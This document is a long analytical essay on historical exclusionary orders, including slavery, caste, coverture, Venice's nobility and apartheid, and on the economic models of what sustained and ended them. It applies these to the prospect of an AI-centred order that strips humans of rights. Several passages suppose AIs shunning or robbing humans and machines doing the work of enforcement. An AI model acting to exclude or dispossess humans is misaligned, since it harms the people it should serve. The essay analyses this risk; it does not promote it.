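Spartan citizens could also lose their place in this order. Each had to contribute food from his own land to a common mess, and he lost his full rights if he could not. Land gradually passed to fewer owners, and Kennell writes that perhaps only a hundred men owned it by the middle of the third century BC. Citizens who lost their full rights did not become helots, but most descendants of earlier citizens had lost those rights while helots were still working the fields.

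### Orders with clearer beginnings

In 1385 Dan I, prince of Wallachia, confirmed that a monastery owned forty families of Roma. The first such document from neighbouring Moldavia dates from 1428. In both countries, now largely in Romania and Moldova, princes, monasteries and nobles bought, sold and gave away Roma until governments freed the last privately owned slaves in 1855 and 1856. The historian Viorel Achim estimates that they numbered about 250,000, or 7 percent of the population, when slavery ended.

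Princes often executed nobles for treason or seized their estates, so Roma slavery did not depend on stable property rights among the nobles who owned slaves. There is no sign that slavery caused the nobles' insecurity, which came mainly from struggles over the throne. For long periods, most peasants who were not slaves were serfs, who could not leave the land.

Venice had far more reliable rules. In 1297 it reserved its Great Council mainly for men who had recently sat in it, and within a few decades membership had become hereditary. The change at first enlarged the council by bringing in many families who were already prominent. After that, the nobles and their families made up only about 5 percent of the city. Commoners could own property, trade and go to court, but they could not vote in the council or hold high office. This exclusion lasted until Napoleon's army arrived in 1797.

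Venice is therefore a good example of the mildest form of exclusion. People there also lost something they had previously been able to hold. A newly rich family could hope for a seat before 1297, but after that such a family's descendants might wait for centuries.

In England, the legal treatise *Glanvill*, from the late 1180s, already placed a wife's property at her husband's disposal. He owned her money and goods outright and controlled the income from her land, though he could not sell the land without her consent. An Act of 1870 let wives keep their wages, and another in 1882 let them own property as if they were single. These restrictions, known as coverture, had lasted almost 700 years in a country with unusually strong property law. But married women are an unusual example of an excluded group, because they lived with insiders, many had been able to own property before they married,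 and they could do so again as widows.

Africans arrived in English Virginia as forced labourers in 1619, and in 1662 the colony made slavery hereditary through the mother. The table counts from 1662. After abolition in 1865, Black men in the South gained the vote and elected Black officials. Southern states then took the vote away, starting with Mississippi's constitution of 1890. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Literacy tests and poll taxes also kept many poor white men from voting, even though they belonged to the favoured group.

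Louisiana is a closer comparison to exclusion under an AI-centred order than American slavery is, because Black voters there had legal rights to lose. They lost those rights within a few years, through legislatures and courts, and did not regain them until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. But they had held the rights for only about 30 years, despite constant violence, so their rights were less secure than the property rights most humans have today.

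Apartheid lasted for a much shorter time than most of these orders. The National Party won power in South Africa in 1948 on a promise of stricter racial separation, and the country held its first election open to all adults in 1994. White South Africans had elections and reliable property law throughout, although the government jailed or silenced white opponents too.

### When an order begins and ends

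These dates look more exact than they are. Apartheid lasted 46 years counting from the 1948 election, or 81 years counting from the 1913 law that barred Black South Africans from buying land in most of the country. It is a short case partly because historians have a separate name for the last and most systematic phase of racial exclusion in South Africa.

American slavery and segregation could count as two orders, lasting 203 and 75 years, or as a single racial order that lasted about 300 years with an interruption. The law changed a great deal when slavery ended, but the case for counting a single order is that the excluded group and many of the families in power stayed the same.

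An exclusionary order may also outlive the state that enforces it. Korean slavery continued when the Chosŏn dynasty replaced the Koryŏ in 1392. American slavery lasted about as long under independent states as it had under British rule after 1662. Untouchability outlasted Hindu kings, Muslim sultans and British governors. Counting each government separately would therefore give many shorter orders. Even that count would not support the claim that exclusion soon destroys itself, because Venice kept its nobility for 500 years under one republic and the Chosŏn dynasty kept hereditary slavery for 494.

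Legal abolition is an equally doubtful end point. Rare cases of slavery continued in Korea until the Korean War of 1950–1953, according to KLWAVE, a website on Korean literature. The gap between law and practice is much wider in India, where people still practise untouchability. Hoff and Pandey cite a national survey from 2011–12 in which 43 percent of Brahmins, the highest-ranking group, said that someone in their household did so. In a study of 1,589 villages in the state of Gujarat, more than 97 percent of the villages did not let Dalits touch other people's water pots. About 95 percent of Indian marriages are still within castes.

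An order's severity can change while it lasts. Slaves in Korea could own property and go to court, and many lived far from their owners and paid a yearly tribute. Even in its best year, one family in the mid-eighteenth century collected tribute from fewer than half of the slaves who owed it. But an owner who beat a disobedient slave to death could escape punishment, while a slave who deliberately killed an owner faced execution by slicing. The average slave probably had more freedom in 1750 than in 1450, but both years count equally towards the 847.

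Exclusion could also become more severe. British officials fitted everyone in India into a fixed ranking of castes, and Hoff and Pandey describe how landowners and factory owners used the system to turn more tenants and labourers into "unclean" workers. In England, the burden on wives depended on wealth. From the late sixteenth century, rich families used trusts to protect a daughter's property from her husband, but poorer wives had no such protection.

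These orders also let some outsiders in while keeping the rule that excluded the rest. Venice admitted 30 new families in 1381, after a war with Genoa, and sold noble status to more than a hundred others from 1646 onwards. In Sparta, 6,000 helots bought their freedom shortly before a battle in 222 BC. An order's long duration therefore does not mean that every outsider's descendants stayed outside, and an order may last more easily if a few outsiders can hope to enter.

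### The orders that nobody remembers

The median duration in the table is 471 years, but famous cases like these are not a fair sample. Many other exclusionary orders were brief. After the American Civil War, Southern legislatures passed the Black Codes to restrict the movement and work of freed people, and Congress overrode most of them within two years. Nazi Germany's Nuremberg Laws, which stripped Jews of citizenship, lasted from 1935 to 1945. The dictator Idi Amin expelled most of Uganda's Asians in 1972 and seized their businesses, but by the 1980s a later government was offering to return the businesses.

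The Nazi order was brief, but the Nazis murdered roughly six million Jews. Adding that order, the Black Codes and the Ugandan expulsion to the table would lower the median duration to 329 years.

A survey of the orders that existed on some past date would also be misleading, because it would overrepresent long-lasting ones. If one order in ten lasts 500 years, the other nine last 20 years each, and they start at random times, then ten orders produce 500 years of long-lasting exclusion and 180 years of the short-lived kind. A survey on a random date would find that about 74 percent of existing orders were long-lasting, even though 90 percent of all orders last only 20 years.

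Systematic datasets reduce this problem, but none solves it. For *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson examined the 66 slaveholding societies in the anthropologist George Murdock's world sample of 186. Because Murdock chose the societies to represent different cultures, not because their slavery was famous, Patterson could study what slavery usually involved. In about three-quarters of the societies with information on race, slaves and owners belonged to what both saw as the same race, so the American colour line was unusual.

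Patterson's sample provides much less evidence about duration, because it describes each society at roughly one point in time. Slavery in any of them might have begun ten years before that point or a thousand. A society that had already given up slavery by then would appear as one without slaves. Patterson also lists large slave systems with approximate dates, but that list leaves out systems that never grew large.

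The first version of the Ethnic Power Relations data, which Andreas Wimmer, Lars-Erik Cederman and Brian Min introduced in 2009, covers 733 ethnic groups in 155 countries from 1946 to 2005, and later versions extend it. For each year, experts judge whether a group shares in national executive power, has no power, or faces deliberate discrimination that keeps it out. Because the data include both groups that gained power and groups that did not, researchers can estimate a hazard rate, which here is the rate at which exclusion ends. For example, if they followed 200 excluded groups for 15 years each and 60 gained a share of power, the rate would be about 2 percent a year.

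This evidence suits a claim about what usually happens, but it covers too short a period and too narrow a form of exclusion. A group shut out from 1750 to 1960 would appear in the data as excluded for 14 years. The period also includes the end of European empires and a worldwide campaign for human rights, so its rates may not apply to 1400 or to an AI-centred order. A group can also lack executive power while its members vote, own property and marry as they like, as many minorities do. We therefore cannot use the data on power to estimate how often states restore basic rights after taking them away.

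### What the dates rule out

Exclusion does not always destroy itself within a few generations. Seven of the nine orders lasted more than 200 years on cautious dates, and coverture, Korean slavery and untouchability each lasted more than 600. At least one of these orders lasted a century or more whichever start dates we choose, and whether or not we count a new dynasty as a new order.

Severe exclusion has lasted for centuries, not just mild exclusion. Venetian commoners kept their property, but Korean and Roma slaves could be given away as property, and the orders that enslaved them lasted 847 and 471 years respectively. A society can also take one group's property without soon making everyone else's insecure. English men, Venetian nobles and white Americans had some of the firmest property rights of their time while excluding others.

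Eight of the nine orders ended in law between 1797 and 1994, when they were between 46 and about 1,550 years old. This fits poorly with another version of the claim, that exclusion wears out after a certain time. If the orders had mainly been wearing out, we would expect them to end at similar ages, not in the same two centuries. Modern cases are easier to date and so more likely to be on the list, but that does not explain why orders that began many centuries apart ended within about 200 years of each other.

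The weaker claim that exclusion usually fails early could still be true, because nobody has counted the failures. The claim that it always fails eventually could also be true, since every order in the table has lost its legal force. But eventual failure would be little comfort to people excluded by an AI-centred order if it took 30 generations.

The historical record is better evidence about excluding AIs than about excluding humans. Several orders whose outsiders were mostly born without rights, as AIs are, lasted for many centuries. The table has fewer examples of a whole group losing rights by legal steps, as humans would have to. The clearest are Venetian commoners, who lost access to office for 500 years, and Black Southerners, who lost the vote for about 70. Neither group lost all its property. None of the long-lasting orders here had insiders who wanted the outsiders gone, because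 such an order can get rid of its outsiders before it has lasted long.

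## What kept exclusionary orders in place

Every order that lasted for centuries gave some insiders a reason to break its rules. An employer could save money by hiring an outcaste, and a shopkeeper could gain customers by serving one. Other insiders liked particular outsiders or pitied them. The orders discussed here, whose outsiders were all human, survived because insiders had too much to lose by breaking the rules, or broke them too rarely to matter.

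### Punishing insiders who break ranks

George Akerlof's *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976) explains how a caste rule can survive even if most people would be better off without it. In this model, a code sets which work each caste may do. Anyone who breaks the code becomes an outcaste, and so does anyone who goes on dealing with that person. A shopkeeper who gives an outcaste a forbidden job loses even the customers who don't care who works for him, because they would become outcastes if they kept buying from him. If everyone expects others to enforce the code, everyone obeys it, even if nobody believes in it, and nobody is ever expelled.

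A group can escape only if its members leave together and can live better by trading with one another and with the outcastes than by obeying. A made-up example shows how large such a group might have to be. A town has 100 households. Each gains 1 a year from every other household it can trade with, and could gain another 20 by dealing with outcastes. If all of them obey the rule, each gets 99. A household that breaks it alone loses all its partners and gets 20. If all 100 broke it, each would get 119. A group that left together would need at least 81 households for each to get more than 99.

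In a breakaway group of *k* households, each member gets *k* − 1 from trade within the group plus 20, which exceeds the 99 each gets if nobody leaves only when *k* is above 80. A majority of 60 would therefore lose by leaving unless others followed. Others might follow, because the households left behind would also have lost trading partners. Once 40 households have left, each of the other 60 gets 59 by staying and 60 by leaving, so they soon leave too. Such a rule could look secure for centuries and then collapse within a few years.

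The anthropologist D. N. Majumdar recorded a case from northern India in 1954. A man whom the Chamar caste had expelled in his own village visited a Chamar in the village of Mohana, who gave him a midday meal without knowing about the expulsion. When this came out, the caste council in Mohana expelled the host too. Choy (2016), in *Constructing Social Division to Support Cooperation*, contrasts this with the Nandiwalla caste in western India, whose members still visited a suspended man and drank with him. A family that honoured a marriage agreement with him usually paid only a small fine. Choy argues that a rule as strict as Akerlof's needs a council to keep track of who has dealt with whom. The Chamars were themselves Dalits, so this case shows the rule being enforced within an excluded caste, not among the people who excluded it.

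Punishment of this kind blocks the competition that Gary Becker expected to wear discrimination down. *Spontaneous Discrimination* (Pȩski and Szentes, 2012) models people who meet in pairs, one as employer and one as worker, where hiring always earns the employer some profit. Everyone is either black or white and also has a visible reputation for associating with one colour or the other. If a white employer hires a black worker who has a black reputation, the employer's own reputation becomes black with probability *γ*. If he turns the worker away, it becomes white with the same probability. He therefore hires only if the profit exceeds *γ* times the difference in value between the two reputations. If *γ* is 0.1 and a white reputation is worth 200 more than a black one, he turns away every such worker who would bring him less than 20.

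In the model, an employer who has no prejudice and wants only money would earn more today by hiring a black worker, as Becker said, but other white people might refuse to hire the employer later. They might also refuse to hire a white worker who had merely acquired a black reputation, so people who fail to shun a rule-breaker are penalised too. Competition fails to end the exclusion because insiders can see one another's dealings. If people had no visible reputations, the only possible outcome in the model would be that employers hired everyone.

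Pȩski and Szentes mention a 1952 study of coal miners in West Virginia that fits this account. White miners happily sat beside Black colleagues on the miners' buses but refused to sit beside the same men on interstate buses. If a settled dislike of Black people explained the refusal, they would have refused on both.

### How refusing outsiders can build trust

Insiders may also shun outsiders because doing so makes insiders more trustworthy to one another. In Choy's model, people look for partners for long-term dealings, such as lending without security. Finding a partner takes effort, and the relationship ends if either partner cheats. The prospect of having to search again keeps both honest. Shunning outsiders makes new partners harder to find, so insiders can trust each other with more.

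If a search costs 10 and everybody accepts everybody, partners can trust each other in any deal where cheating would gain them less than about 10. If the society has two equal groups and people deal only with their own, half of all searches fail, so a cheat has to search twice on average and the limit rises to about 20. In general the limit is *δcG*/*g*, where *c* is the cost of a search, *G* is the number of equal groups, *g* is the number of groups a person deals with, and *δ*, slightly below 1, is the weight people give to the next period relative to this one.

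It is less obvious why someone who happens to meet a willing outsider would refuse. Choy argues that others would expect that person to keep dealing with outsiders, and so to find new partners easily. All of the person's existing partners would then trust them less. In an illustrative case, an ordinary relationship is worth 100, a relationship with a person under suspicion is worth 90, and a vacancy is worth 60. Someone with four partners and one vacancy would gain 30 by accepting the outsider but lose 10 on each existing relationship, or 40 in total, and so would refuse. Someone with only two partners would lose 20 and so would accept.

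This suspicion makes sense only if the outsiders are willing to deal, so when there are two groups, one must refuse to deal and the other must be willing. The anthropologist Adrian Mayer found this pattern in the central Indian village of Ramkheri, where higher castes refused food from lower castes, who accepted food from them. A high-caste man who worked in the city of Indore turned down a lower-caste villager's tea. He explained that he would gladly drink it in Indore, but "I must be careful not to offend anyone here."

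The model explains separation better than exploitation. Its groups are the same size and do equally well, and separation can leave both better off than open dealing. Low castes in India did not benefit in this way. Hoff and Pandey cite Anderson's (2011) study of 120 northern villages, which found that low-caste farmers had 45 percent higher yields where low-caste rather than high-caste people owned the irrigation water. Weak groups may also keep to themselves. Choy (2013) mentions Romani communities in the United States that punish familiarity with outsiders. A closed group creates an exclusionary order only if it controls something that others need, such as water, land or the courts.

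Separation may reduce a country's output less than Becker's argument suggests. *A Division of Laborers* (Cassan, Keniston and Kleineberg, 2021) estimates how India's output would change if caste no longer steered people towards particular occupations. Workers would be better matched to jobs, but the gains would be small, and in some versions of the estimate output would fall, because caste networks would weaken and people would learn less from the previous generation. Hsieh and colleagues, by contrast, found large gains from falling barriers in the United States.

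An experiment by Hoff, Pandey and a colleague in ten northern Indian villages gives some reason to doubt that high-ranking insiders cooperate especially well. Pairs of men repeatedly chose between a safe option and a joint project. The project paid best if both chose it, but a man who chose it alone lost half his stake. By the last round of a pairing, 73 percent of low-caste pairs cooperated, compared with 32 percent of high-caste pairs. Among men who had just lost money this way, the share who chose the project again was 40 percentage points lower for high castes than for low castes. Hoff and Pandey think the high-caste men took the loss as an insult and retaliated. But the men could not leave for a new partner, so the experiment did not test the threat Choy's model relies on.

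Choy also shows that this kind of separation breaks down once courts make enough deals safe for people who don't trust each other. AIs that could inspect one another's minds would need the separation even less.

### Discrimination as a focal point

Employers may discriminate without prejudice or fear of a boycott if each expects the others to do so. *Discrimination as Focal Point* (Kaushik Basu, 2017) gives an example in which one person wants to hire somebody to look after a lawn and another wants to lend money. A worker who gets the loan can buy fertiliser and look after the lawn better, and a worker with a lawn contract is more likely to repay. The employer and the lender therefore each earn 2 if they happen to pick the same worker and 1 if they don't, although neither knows why some workers turn out better. There are two white and two Black workers, all equally able. The table shows what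 the employer and the lender can each expect to earn.

| | Other picks from everyone | Other picks a white worker | Other picks a Black worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Picks from everyone** | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| **Picks a white worker** | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Picks a Black worker** | 1.25 | 1 | 1.5 |

If both pick from everyone, they have a one in four chance of choosing the same worker. If both favour white workers, the chance is one in two. Neither then gains by switching, so the habit can last, and it would be just as stable if both favoured Black workers. Both could also keep treating everyone alike, but that is more fragile. If either even slightly suspects that the other favours white workers, and does not suspect that the other favours Black workers, favouring white workers becomes the better choice.

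Basu uses this to question the usual reading of an experiment in Boston and Chicago. Researchers answered job advertisements with invented résumés and found that a white-sounding name helped an applicant as much as eight years' work experience. The employers may have been prejudiced, but they may also have expected customers and colleagues to work better with a white employee. If so, free competition would not correct the discrimination, because each employer is already making the most profitable choice. AIs could come to avoid human suppliers for the same reason, without disliking humans, if each expected its other partners to deal only with AIs.

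A small group also has trouble punishing those who cheat it. In *Opportunistic Discrimination*, Harbaugh and To (2013) point out that firms trade less often with a minority, so a reputation for treating it fairly is worth less to them. If the majority is large enough, its members only lose by boycotting a firm that cheats the minority, so they keep trading with it. Guive Assadi expects AIs that robbed humans to lose the trust of other AIs. Harbaugh and To's result suggests that they might keep that trust if humans accounted for only a small part of trade.

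### Custom that reproduces itself

An unequal custom can also arise by accident and then keep itself going. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulates a population whose members meet in random pairs to divide some property. Each demands 30, 50 or 70 percent of it. If the two demands add up to more than 100 percent, both get nothing. The table gives the row player's share first.

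| | Other demands 70 | Other demands 50 | Other demands 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demands 70** | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 70 / 30 |
| **Demands 50** | 0 / 0 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 30 |
| **Demands 30** | 30 / 70 | 30 / 50 | 30 / 30 |

Each agent remembers what its last few opponents demanded and makes the demand that would have done best against them. Occasionally it makes a random demand instead. Half the agents are dark and half are light. Colour has no effect on ability, but agents remember their dark and light opponents separately.

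In one run with 100 agents, a class system appeared within 225 periods. Agents of each colour shared equally among themselves, but dark agents demanded 70 from light ones, who settled for 30. In another run, dark agents again shared equally among themselves and dominated the light ones, who could not agree on how to share with one another. Other starting points led to equal shares between the colours.

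Nobody in such a state can do better by changing only their own demand. A light agent whose dark opponents always demand 70 gets 30 by asking for 30 and nothing by asking for half. The custom weakens only if a dark agent happens to meet several light agents who ask for half. If the dark agent remembers ten light opponents, three such meetings are enough to make 50 its best demand, because demanding 70 would then succeed only seven times in ten and bring an average of 49. If it remembers twenty, six such meetings are needed.

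If agents choose at random one time in ten, a light agent asks for half by accident one time in thirty. The chance that a dark agent's memory contains enough of these accidents to change its mind is then about 1 in 270 with a memory of ten, and about 1 in 28,000 with a memory of twenty. Many dark agents also have to change their minds at about the same time, or the light agents will go on giving way, and a simultaneous change becomes less likely as the population grows.

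Axtell and colleagues measured how long agents took to reach equal sharing in a simpler case, where all agents look alike but get stuck in constant disputes. The average time rose exponentially with both memory length and population size, and was more than 100,000 periods with ten agents and a memory length of 13. They could not measure the time to leave a class system because even small populations with short memories almost never left one.

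Equal sharing is still the most stable outcome in the very long run, if errors are rare, memories are long and the population is much larger than the memory length. The simulation therefore supports a version of inclusive convergence, but it could take longer than recorded history. Real customs may change faster, because people deal mostly with neighbours and a small neighbourhood can switch more easily. People can also announce a new rule and agree to follow it, which the simulated agents can't do. AIs might have much longer memories than people and be much more numerous, and both differences would make an unequal custom last longer. But AIs might also find it easier to agree on a new custom.

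### Marking and registration

Insiders can shun outsiders only if they can recognise them. In the United States, people could usually do so by skin colour, but castes in India have no distinguishing physical traits. In many rural areas of India, custom still prescribes each caste's haircuts, clothes and ornaments. Hoff and Pandey describe how four high-caste boys in Gujarat beat a Dalit boy in 2018 for wearing leather shoes. The Greek historian Myron of Priene wrote that Sparta made helots wear dogskin caps.

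States also kept written records of who belonged to the excluded group. Korean officials renewed household registers every three years and listed slaves in them, which helped owners claim people who looked like free commoners. In 1950 South Africa began to assign every resident to a race, and in some years officials reclassified hundreds of people. From 1952 Black South Africans over 16 had to carry a reference book that showed where they were allowed to live and work. South Africa already had pass laws before then, and the sociologist Michael Savage counted more than 17 million arrests and prosecutions under the old and new laws between 1916 and 1984.

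A register of who belongs to an excluded group lets clerks and police identify its members, instead of neighbours. It also makes it harder for members to escape exclusion by moving to a town where nobody knows their family. An order that excluded people without a stake in AI would hardly need to create a register, because companies already record who owns their shares.

### Force

Spartan citizens used terror to control the helots, who lived among them and outnumbered them. According to Plutarch, the authorities sent young men into the countryside with daggers to kill helots they caught on the roads at night. Plutarch also cites Aristotle as saying that Sparta's chief magistrates declared war on the helots every year, so that killing one would not be a religious offence. Thucydides adds that the Spartans once invited helots to put forward those who had fought best, supposedly to free them.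 The Spartans chose about 2,000, crowned them with garlands and then secretly killed them. Some historians doubt this story, but Thucydides gives a plausible reason for the killings, which is that the helots bold enough to claim a reward were also the most likely to lead a revolt.

American slaveholders relied much more on their neighbours. South Carolina set up slave patrols in 1704 and Virginia in 1727. Patrollers stopped Black people on the roads, checked them for written passes from their owners, searched cabins for weapons and whipped those they caught without permission. Authorities drew many patrollers from the militia and could fine men who failed to serve. Around three-quarters of free families in the slave states owned no slaves in 1860, so many patrollers were policing slaves they did not own. Some served for pay or to avoid a fine, and many feared a revolt.

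In Indian villages, high castes could punish a disobedient Dalit without any official force. Hoff and Pandey describe social boycotts in which villagers refuse to employ someone, sell to them or let them have food and water. Such a boycott can be as dangerous as a beating for a person who owns no land.

### Division among the excluded

In many orders the outsiders were numerous enough to be dangerous if they acted together. B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader who chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, thought the graded inequality of caste prevented them from uniting. Caste ranked groups in an "ascending scale of reverence and a descending scale of contempt", rather than simply putting one group above everyone else, so all but the lowest had somebody to look down on.

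A ranking with several levels protects those at the top because some of the groups below them would not gain standing from equality. In an example with five castes of equal size, each caste's standing is the number of castes below it minus the number above it. From top to bottom, the scores are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Equality would give every caste 0, so only the bottom two would gain. The second caste may resent the first, but it would lose standing if the ranking disappeared.

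The lowest castes were divided too. Hoff and Pandey report that these castes' origin stories typically describe their own caste's fall from a high position through an accident or a trick, but contain no objection to the ranking itself. Exclusion from temples and schools and a high-caste ban on large weddings also left them few occasions to build solidarity.

An experiment in Uttar Pradesh, with more than 200 groups of three men, suggests that this had lasting effects. The first man could pass 50 rupees to the second, which the experimenters would triple. The second could then send back 100 rupees or keep everything. The third man saw what happened and could pay 2 rupees to take 10 from the second. The men never met, but invented surnames revealed their castes.

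When the player who stood to be cheated belonged to the same caste as the man who could punish, high-caste men punished cheats by 8.8 rupees more than honest players, while low-caste men punished them by only 4.6 rupees more. This gap between high-caste and low-caste men disappeared when the victim came from a different caste, so low-caste men were less inclined to avenge members of their own caste rather than more lenient in general. The finding held after allowing for wealth and education.

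### What people believed

High-caste religious texts taught that Untouchables had committed crimes in earlier lives and were unclean from birth. This gave insiders a reason to think exclusion was just. Even Gandhi, who campaigned against untouchability, at one time defended hereditary occupations as a law of life.

Exclusion could last even when the excluded did not accept the beliefs used to justify it. According to Hoff and Pandey, people from low castes don't regard themselves as impure, but they always have to remember how others will see them. Hoff and Pandey tested how this affects performance by paying 336 boys in Uttar Pradesh to solve mazes in groups of six, nearly all from different villages. In some sessions the experimenter told the boys nothing about one another, and low-caste and high-caste boys did about equally well. In others, the experimenter first announced each boy's name,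 village, father, grandfather and caste. Low-caste boys solved an average of 6.90 mazes in these sessions, compared with 8.61 in sessions without the announcement, while high-caste boys did about equally well in both.

One explanation is that the announcement undermined the low-caste boys' confidence. A model by Karla Hoff and Joseph Stiglitz shows how a small loss of confidence can grow. For example, suppose a person's chance of success is 0.2 plus 0.7 times their confidence, and their confidence is the share of past attempts they count as successes. Someone who counts every success eventually succeeds 67 percent of the time, while someone who attributes a quarter of their successes to luck eventually succeeds 42 percent of the time, and these poor results seem to confirm the stereotype.

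The boys may instead have expected unfair treatment. In a later experiment at the same site, boys could take a sure payment or try to win more by solving a puzzle. In some sessions, all the boys had the same caste status, and the experimenter announced it. When someone in these sessions had discretion to decide whether a boy had succeeded, 67 percent of low-caste boys refused the gamble, compared with 30 percent of high-caste boys. When success triggered the reward automatically, there was no significant difference. Such distrust may be realistic. Hoff and Pandey cite crime data for 2001 to 2010 in which violence against low castes and tribal groups rose as their living standards caught up with those of high castes.

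The second explanation, that people expect to be punished for success, seems more likely to hold generally. In a 2018 study of more than 2,000 Dutch pupils, Flore, Mulder and Wicherts found that reminding girls of a stereotype about their sex did not lower their mathematics scores. Expecting punishment can keep people in a low position even if they are confident of their ability.

### How much help ordinary insiders had to give

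Some exclusionary rules could last with very little cooperation from ordinary insiders. A husband who thought of his wife as an equal could let her run a shop, but under coverture he could not give her the right to sue in her own name. The courts kept enforcing the rule however many husbands ignored it at home. Virginia similarly restricted its slaveholders. From 1806 it required most newly freed people to leave the state within a year, so even an owner who opposed slavery could do little to make Virginia a place where Black people lived freely.

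Patrols needed many more people, but not everyone. If half the men stayed at home, the rest could still watch some of the roads. A boycott is much easier to break. If one of a village's twenty shops keeps selling to the victim, the other nineteen lose business and the victim can still buy goods. Councils that wanted boycotts to work therefore had to punish people who helped outcastes, as the council in Mohana did.

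Few of these insiders had to approve of the order. It mattered more that they expected others to go along and that others could see what they did. The high-caste man from Indore would have accepted the tea if nobody from his village had been watching, and some patrollers served to avoid a fine. Humans excluded by a large society of AIs would have a better chance of overcoming their exclusion if some AIs could trade with them unnoticed. If a few owners of AIs excluded everyone else, they might not need ordinary insiders, because machines could do the work of the patrollers and the clerks.

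## What ended exclusionary orders

For an order's fall to support the claim that exclusion undermines itself, exclusion must have helped to cause the fall, as in a slave revolt. Exclusion sometimes contributes less directly, by leaving an order too weak to survive an attack or crisis that had another cause. The excluded group's later treatment also matters, since a group can escape one kind of exclusion and fall straight into another.

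The table gives the main causes and results of nine endings. The outsiders were all human.

| Order | What ended it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Untouchability in India | The constitution of independent India, after decades of Dalit campaigning | Legal equality and reserved seats, though the practice continues |
| Hereditary slavery in Korea | Runaway slaves, a state short of taxpayers, a royal decree | Full abolition in 1894, then Japanese rule over all Koreans from 1910 |
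| Coverture in England | Acts of Parliament, after a campaign by women | Property rights, but no vote in national elections until 1918 |
| Venice's closed nobility | Napoleon's army | Austrian rule, with no Great Council for nobles or commoners |
| Slavery in Wallachia and Moldavia | Laws by reforming governments, which paid the owners | Freedom, often without land, and deportations of Roma in 1942 |
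| Helotage in Sparta | A Theban invasion in Messenia, gradual decline in Laconia | A free Messenian state, little evidence for Laconia |
| American slavery | The Civil War | The vote for Black men, then segregation |
| Segregation in the American South | The civil rights movement, the courts and federal law | Equal rights in law, large gaps in wealth |
| Apartheid in South Africa | Revolt, economic pressure and negotiation | Equal rights in law, large gaps in wealth |

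Venice is the clearest case of an exclusionary order that ended with almost no involvement from the commoners it excluded. Its Great Council voted to abolish itself in May 1797 because French troops were at the edge of the lagoon. Most of the other endings had several causes, and historians disagree about how much each one mattered.

### When the excluded rebelled

Revolt achieved the most in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christopher Brown, a historian of slavery at Columbia University, called it the wealthiest slave colony in the Americas at the time. Nearly nine in ten of its people were slaves. They rebelled in 1791, and two years later French officials offered them freedom in return for help against Spanish and British invaders. Napoleon sent an army to regain control in 1802, but the former slaves and yellow fever destroyed it. Haiti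 declared independence in 1804.

Exclusion did help to destroy this order. The planters had grown rich by importing so many Africans that slaves outnumbered white people by more than ten to one. But slaves had greatly outnumbered them for decades without winning their freedom. The French Revolution changed this by setting planters, free people of colour and officials from Paris against one another.

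No slave revolt before the Haitian Revolution had permanently ended slavery in a whole society. Brown finds it surprising that slaves in the Americas rebelled at all, because owners punished small offences by cutting off ears or limbs. Skin colour also made it hard for people who escaped to stay free. Some founded settlements in the backcountry, but these could leave slavery intact elsewhere. In 1739, communities of runaways in Jamaica secured their own freedom through treaties that required them to return new runaways.

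Two revolts in 1831 had opposite results. In August, Nat Turner and other slaves in Virginia killed about 55 white people. The state legislature debated gradual emancipation, rejected it and tightened restrictions on Black people. In December, tens of thousands of slaves in Jamaica stopped work or burned plantations. Troops crushed the revolt within weeks, but it helped convince members of the British Parliament that slavery endangered the colonies. In 1833, Parliament voted to abolish slavery. One difference was that Virginia's legislators lived among slaves, and many owned some, while the politicians who decided whether slavery would continue in Jamaica were 4,000 miles away.

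Success in one place could also make slavery more profitable in another. After Saint-Domingue's sugar exports collapsed, planters in Cuba and Brazil expanded production and bought more slaves.

### How often excluded groups rebel

Famous revolts give little idea of how often exclusion leads to rebellion. *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min, 2010) used the Ethnic Power Relations data to count outbreaks of armed conflict between governments and ethnic groups from 1946 to 2005. A group-year in the table is one group observed for one year.

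| Group's position | Group-years | Outbreaks | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares national power | 8,241 | 27 | 0.33% |
| Has only regional autonomy | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
| Has no power | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Faces active discrimination | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |
| Has declared itself separate | 476 | 19 | 3.99% |

After allowing for national income, group size and past conflict, Cederman and colleagues found that excluded groups were about three times as likely to rebel as groups that shared power. Groups whose position had worsened in the previous two years were about five times as likely to rebel as groups in government. Humans under an AI-centred order would be in this position, since they would have lost the power they hold now.

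Even so, rebellion was rare. At 0.93 percent a year, a group facing discrimination would have a 39 percent chance of going a century without rebelling. The figures also include rebellions that failed, and only half of the conflicts killed more than a thousand people in any single year. If one rebellion in ten succeeded, which is only a guess, such a group would have about a 9 percent chance per century of ending its exclusion by force.

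Rulers who exclude more people are not always in more danger. *How Ethnic Exclusion Influences Rebellion and Leader Survival* reports a computer simulation in which rebellion was most likely under partly exclusive regimes. When leaders needed only a few supporters, those who excluded almost everyone lasted longer than those who were moderately exclusive. Leaders who included more groups were more likely to lose power to disappointed members of their own coalition. A simulation can't establish that real rulers face these incentives, but it describes one way exclusion could protect a ruler while angering outsiders.

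### The Swing riots and the vote

The threat of a rebellion can change an order if insiders make concessions to prevent it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites extend the franchise because they fear revolution. *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, by Aidt and Franck, tests this explanation on Britain's Reform Act of 1832.

In August 1830 English farm labourers began burning haystacks, breaking threshing machines and demanding money from farmers. The Swing riots, named after the mythical Captain Swing whose name appeared on threatening letters, peaked that November. They fell between two general elections, the second of which, in 1831, was in effect a referendum on reform. In that election the pro-reform Whigs and their Radical allies raised their share of English seats from 42.9 to 56.6 percent.

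Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Among constituencies with similar voting histories and economies, each extra riot was associated with a 0.47 percentage point rise in the Whig share. They estimate that the riots raised that share from 42.9 to 48.1 percent. They describe this increase as about half of the total rise, but it is closer to two-fifths.

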